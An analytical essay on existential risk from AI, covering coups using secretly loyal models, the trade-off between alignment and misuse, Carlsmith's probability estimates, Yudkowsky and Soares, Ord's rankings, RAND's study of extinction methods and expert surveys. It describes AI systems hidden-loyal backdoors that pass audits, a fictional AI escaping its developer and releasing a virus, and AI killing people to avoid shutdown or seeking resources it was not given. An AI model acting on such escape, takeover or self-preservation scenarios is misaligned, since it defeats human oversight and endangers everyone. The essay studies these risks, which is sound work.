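A few people at an AI company could also train its models to be secretly loyal to them, and governments might then use the models in their armed forces. The models would pass the security tests and behave normally until those people wanted to take power. If the company used the models to develop their successors, the hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. The plotters might not need many machines, since a few battalions have been enough for some successful coups.

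The third way relies on exclusive access. Leaders of an AI project, or the officials who oversee it, might be the only people able to use a system with superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. They could use it to increase their power over months, at first without soldiers, until they were strong enough for an open coup.

The two questions also do not settle how to classify a system with a secret loyalty. Suppose insiders train a system to obey them, and an army then buys it. The system is misaligned from the army's point of view because it works against its users, but it is fully obedient to the insiders and would stop if they told it to. An inspector would need much the same methods to find this hidden loyalty as to find a goal the system had learned by mistake, even though someone put the loyalty there deliberately.

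A coup of this kind would face serious obstacles. No country has enough capable robots to replace its army, and legislatures can refuse to buy systems that answer to one person. If other countries or companies had AI of similar quality, the plotters would also have opponents with the same abilities. But some of these obstacles could weaken gradually for ordinary commercial or military reasons. For example, an army that adopts AI soldiers to keep up with its rivals could unintentionally make a coup easier.

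A successful coup in one country would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. For it to become one, the new rulers would have to dominate the rest of the world and then hold on to power indefinitely. The argument about loyal machines applies to holding on to power as well as to the coup itself, because regimes often fall when their own soldiers and officials desert them. It applies less to dominating the rest of the world, which depends on how far ahead of other countries the rulers are.

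Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies make rules against helping with coups, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one secretly loyal model can't control all of them. Most of these measures divide power among people, and they would do much less about a system whose goals no person had chosen.

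The plotters would also risk losing control of their own AI. A ruler who dismisses his human staff no longer has the people who might notice the AI pursuing its own goals, and he has to trust it with the armed forces when hardly anyone is left to check it. An attempted coup could therefore end with a misaligned system in power instead of the ruler.

### How obedience lowers one risk and raises another

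Almost any plan to rule through AI requires the AI to follow instructions, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung base their argument on this. Nobody could carry out a long plan with a misaligned system that kept departing from it. Developers who made a powerful system obedient would therefore provide what such plans had lacked.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then look at how developers align models in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The procedure works for whatever the people prefer, so if they consistently picked cruel answers, it would produce a crueller model.

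Developers can use representation engineering to alter a model's internal activity and make it more honest or less inclined to seek power, but they could also use it to make the model less honest. Constitutional AI is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which a model supplies the feedback in place of people. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that it makes harmful systems easier to train too.

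How far someone can exploit this depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can send it messages can try to get it to break its rules. Customers allowed to retrain the model can often undo its safety training cheaply. People who have the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can change almost anything about it. Its designers have the most access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario, and they include designers acting under pressure from a government or a dictator.

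The conflict is clearest in corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or redirect a system. Safety researchers want it because they can repair a corrigible system that has a faulty goal. But anyone who steals the system can give it new goals in the same way. A system that firmly resisted misuse would be of little use to a thief, but its makers would struggle to repair it if they had made a mistake.

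Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that alignment work may still be worthwhile even if it increases the risk of misuse, depending on how much it changes each risk. To use invented figures, suppose that alignment work cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 5% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 8%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from about 22% to about 13%. But if the chance of takeover started at 5% and fell to 3%, the same increase in misuse would raise the total from about 7% to about 11%. People who disagree about the danger of takeover can therefore also disagree about whether a particular alignment technique makes the world safer.

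### Why the trade-off is not inevitable

The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that the trade-off follows from the meaning of alignment, because a completely aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They argue that the danger depends on whose goals the system serves. A system aligned only with a company's board endangers nearly everyone else, because it gives their interests no weight. But if a system is aligned with every being whose interests matter morally, no one is left out, and alignment does not imply misuse.

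Alignment comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a dictator's complicated plans. A system that did not plan ahead, or whose goals could be completed, might be less inclined to seek power but no more useful to someone who wanted to misuse it. A partially aligned system could also combine the dangers of misuse and power-seeking, if it obeyed one catastrophic order and later turned on its owner.

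An AI aligned with everybody is easier to define than to build, because people want incompatible things. Somebody has to decide how to weigh their wishes, which gives that person a good deal of power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also concede that people with enough access could retrain the system to serve a smaller group. Their argument shows that an AI can in principle be aligned without making misuse more likely, but whether this happens in practice depends on who controls the training.

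They are more hopeful about laws and institutions, many of which would reduce both risks. Moving more slowly would give companies and countries more time to find wrongly learned goals and to keep dangerous systems away from criminals. Independent risk assessments before release, legal liability and checks on customers could also reduce both risks.

Publishing a model's weights is a harder case. It lets more people misuse the model and makes it harder to ensure that everyone deploys it safely. But it also helps independent researchers study alignment and prevents a few companies from monopolising powerful AI.

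On the technical side, they favour research on robustness, which means keeping a system's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. A robust model would be harder for a criminal to persuade, and nobody would learn from the research how to give it new goals. Some of the trade-off remains, because a perfectly robust system with bad goals might resist its makers too. They also recommend AI control, a set of methods for keeping a system safe even if it is trying to subvert its overseers.

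### Whether superintelligence only enlarges misuse and accident

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that superintelligence adds a new kind of risk. A tyrant's use of an obedient superintelligence would be misuse with a more powerful tool. Harm from a flawed one would be an accident, and Bostrom himself wrote that its makers "might make a mistake". The cyberattacks of late 2026 fit this view, because AI has made them faster and cheaper while familiar defences still prevent nearly all of them. If a stronger system only makes old problems bigger, the right response is more of what already works: better security, more careful engineering and tighter limits on access.

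This is largely right about the ruler. His AI would make him stronger than earlier dictators and perhaps harder to remove, but the danger would still come from one person's ambition. Davidson and colleagues' recommendations apply to AI the old remedy of dividing power so that nobody can seize all of it.

The opposing argument starts from the assumption that every human means well, so there are no criminals or tyrants and nobody would give a machine a destructive goal. Four of the five cases disappear, but the careful laboratory can still build a system that has learned the wrong goal. If that system were a superintelligence, it could take over the world without anyone wanting it to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare misaligned AI to superintelligent extraterrestrials on their way to Earth with the power to enslave or destroy humanity. People would be right to worry even if they had no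 theory of what the extraterrestrials wanted. The comparison leaves out developers' ability to shape an AI's goals and study weaker versions first, but human goodwill would not remove the danger in either case.

Accidents also happen to people who mean well, so the argument from good intentions distinguishes flawed superintelligence only from misuse. To distinguish it from accidents too, one has to look at how the failure would unfold.

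Bostrom considered accidents with self-replicating nanorobots a smaller concern than malicious use, because responsible engineers could prevent accidents, for instance by making the robots dependent on a material that doesn't occur in nature or confining them to sealed environments. These safeguards are reliable partly because the robots, unlike a superintelligence with a faulty goal, would not try to get around them.

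At first, then, the risk differs from an ordinary accident only in degree, because developers can still switch a faulty system off and try again. It becomes distinct when the system is capable enough to defeat their attempts to correct it. We can learn little about that situation from the recent cyberattacks, because people carried them out with tools under their control.

Safeguards differ in the same way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that social conditions affect misuse much more than they affect a sudden takeover. Whether someone misuses a system depends on who has access to it, what else they would need and who is watching them. A government can change all of these after the system's release, but it can change little once a system has the goal of overpowering society and the freedom and ability to do so.

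## The argument that advanced AI is a leading extinction risk

A superintelligence that overpowered society might still leave people alive. The claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction therefore goes further than the claim that it could take over the world. The full argument has six steps:

1. Superintelligence is feasible soon.
2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build it.
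3. Its goals may be faulty.
4. It could gain control of the world.
5. People could never win that control back.
6. People would not survive the loss.

Anyone who calls AI a *leading* extinction risk also has to compare it with other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to put numbers on a chain like this. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which would mean being better than people at nearly everything. The argument also doesn't require one system to defeat all the others. Chimpanzees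 have no say in how the world is run, even though no single human institution rules it, and people could end up in a similar position among many competing AI systems.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
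| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

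He rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

To show how strong the incentives could be, Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines, cure cancer and plan winning election campaigns, but ready to seize power if they saw a good opportunity. Even if people knew about the danger and kept the chimpanzees under guard, somebody would ask the chimpanzees for a vaccine in a pandemic. Politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to rivals that accepted it.

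Some of what was uncertain in 2021 is much less uncertain now. Companies have built AI agents that plan, break into computers and seek resources they were not given, and they have invested heavily in building more capable ones. Someone who treats the first two premises as settled and keeps Carlsmith's original numbers for the other four gets about 10%.

### Whether the product is too low or too high

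Multiplying probabilities can make almost any conclusion look unlikely if there are enough premises. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone reluctant to put any premise above 80% will get at most 26% from six premises and 11% from ten, however good the evidence is.

It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power, people would have learned that their safeguards were failing, and complete disempowerment would probably look more likely than it does now. And the conclusion could be true even if one premise were false, for example if a laboratory built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

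Carlsmith acknowledges these problems and treats his product as a lower bound. As a partial check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%, almost the same answer. He admits that he was already used to thinking in six premises, so the agreement is weak evidence. In a forum discussion of the work, *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he adds that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many things must happen for it to be true.

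The choice of what to list also affects the result. Carlsmith lists things that would have to go wrong, but someone could equally list things that would have to go right: developers find a reliable way to align powerful systems, every leading company uses it, and nobody steals a system and retrains it. Multiplying those probabilities could make safety look unlikely.

Other critics think the probabilities assigned to the premises are too high. Rohin Shah, lead author of the Google DeepMind safety paper, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% using his own numbers, which he chose before looking at Carlsmith's. Carlsmith himself suspects that visions of the future as specific as the one his premises describe are usually wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

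Today's models learn about human values from text, which is one reason to lower the estimate. Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that the game-playing systems that led the field a few years earlier had no information about ethics. He adds that language models are not inherently agents, so the older takeover scenarios do not directly apply to them. This second point is weaker now that companies routinely turn language models into agents.

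Carlsmith's estimates for damage and disempowerment depend on how people respond to early warnings, and he gives examples on both sides. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and scientists have refrained from cloning humans. But climate change has continued to get worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were reaching a consensus about climate change by the 1980s.

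The AI incidents of July 2026 were warnings of this kind, and people stopped the agents. Carlsmith expects such warnings to become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will catch, whether or not developers have solved the underlying problem. A drop in incidents would therefore not by itself show that they had solved it.

### Why losing control does not mean extinction

Carlsmith's 95% is the probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, not that it would kill anyone. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts his argument, also treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims. Neither argument includes extinction as a step. A species can lose control of its future to another species without going extinct, as wild chimpanzees have.

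In *My views on "doom"* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one, so he thought about half of all takeovers would leave most people alive. If the same were true of Carlsmith's scenarios, his original 5% chance of catastrophe would include about a 2.5% chance that most people die, and a lower chance that everyone does.

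Killing everyone may be much worse than killing almost everyone. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and survivors could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

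A system in control of the world could have several reasons to kill people. One would be to stop them from trying to switch it off, even if it had no hostility toward them. Carlsmith points out that AI systems would have some advantages in a war with people. Biological weapons do not infect software, and a system with copies in many places might have no "return address" for nuclear retaliation. People would have advantages too, since they designed the world's infrastructure for their own use. A system that still needed human workers would have a reason to keep some of them alive until robots could do the work.

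Extinction might also take a lifetime. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if people could no longer have children, humanity would not yet be extinct, and that whether it died out would depend on biology and the available technology. An AI system that only prevented births would leave people decades to find a remedy, unless it also stopped them from finding one.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: why everyone would die

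Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die.

They start from how companies make AI, which they describe as growing it rather than crafting it. Engineers write a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. The engineers understand the procedure, but they can't read the numbers well enough to tell what goals the system has, so they can't choose those goals directly.

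Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and their descendants enjoy sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Nobody could have predicted this from knowing only what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to develop equally strange preferences, and they think living, free people would almost certainly not be the best way to satisfy those preferences.

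They don't claim to know how the superintelligence would win. An amateur playing chess against the best program can't predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. They illustrate the idea with a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, hides, and releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. Desperate for treatments, people give AI more computing power and laboratories, until Sable no longer needs humans.

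In their view, people would die mainly because the superintelligence was indifferent to them. It might kill them to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, or use the materials and energy they need to live. Even if it ignored them, waste heat from its factories and computers could eventually make Earth too hot for life. They also reject the hope that it would keep people as trading partners, since people could end up like horses after the car arrived, which could still pull carts but were no longer worth feeding in such large numbers.

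Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers normally solve problems by trial and error, but argue that AI developers can make mistakes safely only with systems too weak to take over, and must get the first sufficiently powerful one right. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often can't repair after launch. They therefore want an international ban on developing superintelligence, with monitoring of advanced chips.

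The comparison with evolution is weaker than the book suggests. Evolution had no aims and could not look at its results and change course, whereas developers can choose the training data, test the system and retrain it. Carlsmith makes a related point about chimpanzees, which did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. Developers' control is a reason to expect better results than evolution's, but it doesn't guarantee good ones. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that developers have some influence over what a system learns but can easily misjudge it.

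Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence is another problem. Even if each stage of their argument were 80% or 90% probable, the stages combined would not make the conclusion nearly certain. They would reply that many paths lead to extinction, because almost any unintended goal would produce it. That reply depends largely on whether a superintelligence with unintended goals could leave people alone.

### Would it cost too much to spare people?

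Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, so even very slight concern for people would be enough for it to spare them. Christiano has argued that AI systems might well care this much, since they learn from human writing and developers train them to be helpful.

Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight just because Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. He gave the example of the businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time. The same fraction of Arnault's wealth would be $77, but he won't send a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford it.

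This is right about a system that doesn't care about people at all. The example is less convincing for a system that cares slightly, because a billionaire who cared even a little about strangers would surely pay $77 to save all of them. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the system would care about people at all. Carlsmith also mentions the hope that intelligent agents might cooperate for strategic reasons even if they don't care about each other, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this when one side is much more powerful.

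The superintelligence would also give up more by sparing people early on, before it had expanded into space. Earth would then be its only source of materials, and people might still be able to build a rival or damage its computers. The argument that it would give up little by sparing people works best for a system that is already secure and has plentiful resources. That argument also allows for mass death, since a slight preference for human survival could be satisfied by keeping a few thousand people in a reserve.

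### Ord's ranking

Ord made the best-known comparison of AI with other dangers in *The Precipice* (2020), where he estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
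| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All dangers combined | 1 in 6 |

Toby Ord explained in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) that his estimate of the risk from AI combines a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than themselves this century with a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future.

The figures for natural hazards have much better support. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping them out each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, or about two in a billion. The true risk must therefore be much lower, and Ord thinks it can't be much more than 1 in 10,000 per century. The same argument can't show that the risk from AI is low, because humans have no record of surviving superintelligence, but the lack of a record doesn't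 show that the risk is high either.

People who rank AI above other dangers usually argue that an intelligent adversary can adapt. Ord uses the same idea to explain why he rates engineered pandemics so far above natural ones. Evolution selects natural viruses for their ability to spread, which killing every host doesn't improve, but someone designing a virus as a weapon can aim directly at killing people. An AI system trying to kill everyone could go further, because it could look for survivors and try another method if the virus failed. Nuclear fallout can't adapt when people take shelter or find a way to grow food.

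Ord's ranking is an imperfect guide to extinction risk because he estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. If every existential catastrophe caused by an engineered pandemic killed everyone, more than a third of those caused by AI would have to do the same for AI to remain the greater extinction risk.

Ord also warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics differ by only a factor of three. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* expresses doubt that anyone can be even that precise about such questions. Ord's estimates for AI and nuclear war differ by a factor of a hundred, so reversing their order would take a much larger error.

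The scope of "unaligned AI" is also unclear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord mainly describes a system that seizes control but also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual transfer of power to AI. If the 1 in 10 estimate includes all of these, it supports concern about AI in general more than concern about flawed superintelligence.

Any ranking based on uncertain estimates also tends to exaggerate whatever comes first. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The danger ranked first will almost certainly have an estimate of 1 in 100, ten times its true probability. This effect is strongest where evidence is scarcest, so it affects AI much more than asteroids. It is a reason to lower the estimate for AI, though it doesn't show that AI is ranked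 in the wrong place.

### RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, tested the adversary argument in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician were all sceptical about the danger. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They examined whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, but not whether it would try.

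They concluded that an AI system probably could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. Fires in the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Billions might die, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. Ord agrees that there is no known scientific mechanism by which a war with current arsenals would cause extinction, though he expects the arsenals to grow.

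Pathogens were a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached, and an AI system could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the system would have to reach them another way.

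Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could leave people with nowhere to live. An AI system would have to get these gases produced without international monitors stopping it.

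The team identified four things an AI system would need in every scenario: the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The Sociable, a technology news site, quotes the RAND report as concluding that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone intended it, and that even then it would be very difficult. But Vermeer wrote that someone could plausibly build an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

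RAND's study is a good answer to anyone who infers extinction directly from an AI's intelligence, because it shows how much physical work extinction would take and how many chances people might have to interrupt it. But it does not rule extinction out, and an adaptable adversary would be better able than a terrorist to use the two methods it found most threatening. The study also examined the methods separately, although RAND acknowledges that an attacker might combine them. For example, poisoning the atmosphere could kill communities that had isolated themselves from a disease.

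Two assumptions also limit how far the RAND study applies to superintelligence. First, most of the obstacles it describes depend on people still being able to monitor factories, guard weapons and organise a defence. A superintelligence that had already taken over would face much less resistance and could spend decades finding the last survivors. Second, the study looked at dangers that people already recognise and found that extinction would have to be deliberate. That finding does not cover the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which extinction is a side effect of rebuilding the planet for some other purpose.

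The team's reasoning could also be mistaken. Bostrom argues that when an analysis gives a very low risk, most of the remaining danger may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. If the team were 99% sure that a nuclear winter could not kill everyone, the 1% chance of being wrong would matter more than any tiny risk in its calculations. The same caution applies to arguments that extinction is nearly certain.

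RAND's results also make it harder to rank AI separately from other extinction risks. If an AI system's most plausible weapon is an engineered disease, AI and engineered pandemics are partly the same danger, and better disease surveillance would reduce both. Vermeer recommends better surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons, controls on the most powerful greenhouse gases, and research on AI safety. He opposes stopping AI development altogether because people value its likely benefits and the danger is so uncertain.

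### Who accepts the ranking and who rejects it

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. The signatories wanted the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside threats like nuclear war and pandemics, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

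The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included people as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. In 2026 Sanders and Casar proposed legislation for a ban in the United States.

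Other experts reject the ranking. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies, and to remain under human control. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base their priorities on estimates like Ord's. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take a middle position, arguing that extinction scenarios deserve serious study but warning against treating them as established forecasts.

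The signatures show that concern about extinction is common among people who know the technology well. They are weaker evidence for the ranking, because the 2023 statement puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, not above them. The statement also doesn't say how AI might cause extinction, so it could be signed by someone worried only about terrorists using AI to design a virus or someone worried only about a superintelligence with faulty goals. The 2025 statement is more specific about the technology but less specific about the danger, since it lists extinction alongside other concerns such as economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties.

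The company leaders' signatures are especially hard to interpret. Critics suspect that warnings about extinction make the companies' products sound powerful and encourage rules that would keep out smaller competitors. But executives also take a commercial risk when they tell customers and governments that their industry could kill everyone. Continuing to build AI doesn't show that they were insincere, because each may believe that a less careful rival would otherwise build advanced AI first. Carlsmith's second premise describes this kind of incentive.

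## What the probability estimates measure

People can sign a statement about extinction without saying how likely they think it is. Among experts who do give numbers, Grey and Segerie list estimates of "doom" from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Part of this range is real disagreement, but people also define "doom" differently. Some mean that everyone dies, while others mean that humanity permanently loses control or that the future is far worse than it could have been.

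### The main estimates

In 2002 Bostrom gave his subjective opinion that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure has no deadline. It covers every danger on his list, including nuclear war and nanotechnology, and it counts disasters that people survive, so it is not an estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction.

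The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which dealt directly with extinction. From June to October, 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and 80 specialists made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but no reason to disagree with everyone else, even if they are right.

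In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers a broader question (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. One version of the question was about the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

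Only about 15% of the researchers responded, so worried people might be overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that a few committed activists did not produce the result. But it also means that many respondents were guessing about something they had hardly considered, and AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

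The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest of these surveys, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. A standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. They did this separately for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

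Each answer assumes that its scenario comes true, so neither is an overall probability. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier description of the panel, says that experts on average gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. If the remaining 49% carried a risk between the other two, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be roughly 4% to 8%. This is only an illustration, since it combines medians with averages from an earlier survey. One reader also argued that the organisers had misreported the answers about the scenarios.

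In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a more specific and more alarming personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported the estimate after one of his colleagues resigned over similar concerns. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news brief, Hubinger considers current models low-risk and is worried about a superintelligence that emerges through recursive self-improvement.

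| Source and date | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | One philosopher | Existential disaster from any cause | None | At least 25% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
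| AI Impacts, 2023 | About a quarter of respondents | The same | 100 years | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About a quarter of respondents | The same, through human inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Hubinger, 2026 | One AI safety researcher | AI kills everyone | Ten years | More than 10% |

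### How wording changes the answer

People give much higher probabilities for disasters that fall short of extinction. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, four times their estimate for extinction. The superforecasters put it at 2.13%, between five and six times their estimate for extinction.

Even one person's estimates can differ this much, though each could reasonably be called a probability of "doom". Grey and Segerie's list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%.

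News reports sometimes blur these outcomes. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon, but the extinction mentioned in the headline is a different outcome. Reports also differ on the conditions attached to an estimate. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises Hubinger's estimate as applying "without proper safeguards", while CBS News reports it without that condition.

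Adding a deadline to a question should lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, because anything that happens within a century also happens eventually. In the AI Impacts survey, a 100-year deadline left the median unchanged and lowered the mean only slightly, to 14.4%. The respondents may have thought that any catastrophe would happen this century. Or they may have been reporting how worried they were, without thinking much about dates.

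The answers about loss of control are harder to explain because their median was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. Human inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it should be no more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions of the question, but AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Mentioning a particular cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. If so, asking about each category separately and adding up the answers could inflate the total even if the categories were distinct.

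The estimates depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. An audience at a public event at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and its mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most. AI had also improved a great deal in the more than two years between the survey and the event.

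### Misuse, misalignment and uploads in the surveys

None of these surveys gives separate probabilities for extinction through misuse and through misalignment. The AI Impacts question about loss of control comes closest, but there is no equivalent question about misuse. Grace and colleagues found that more than half of respondents thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about several scenarios, including authoritarian control. These ratings don't measure probability, since someone might be extremely concerned about an unlikely disaster.

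The 2026 panel distinguished between causes for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately turning AI into a weapon. This is useful evidence about which AI accidents and attacks people expect first, but a disaster that kills 50 people may have quite different causes from one that kills everyone.

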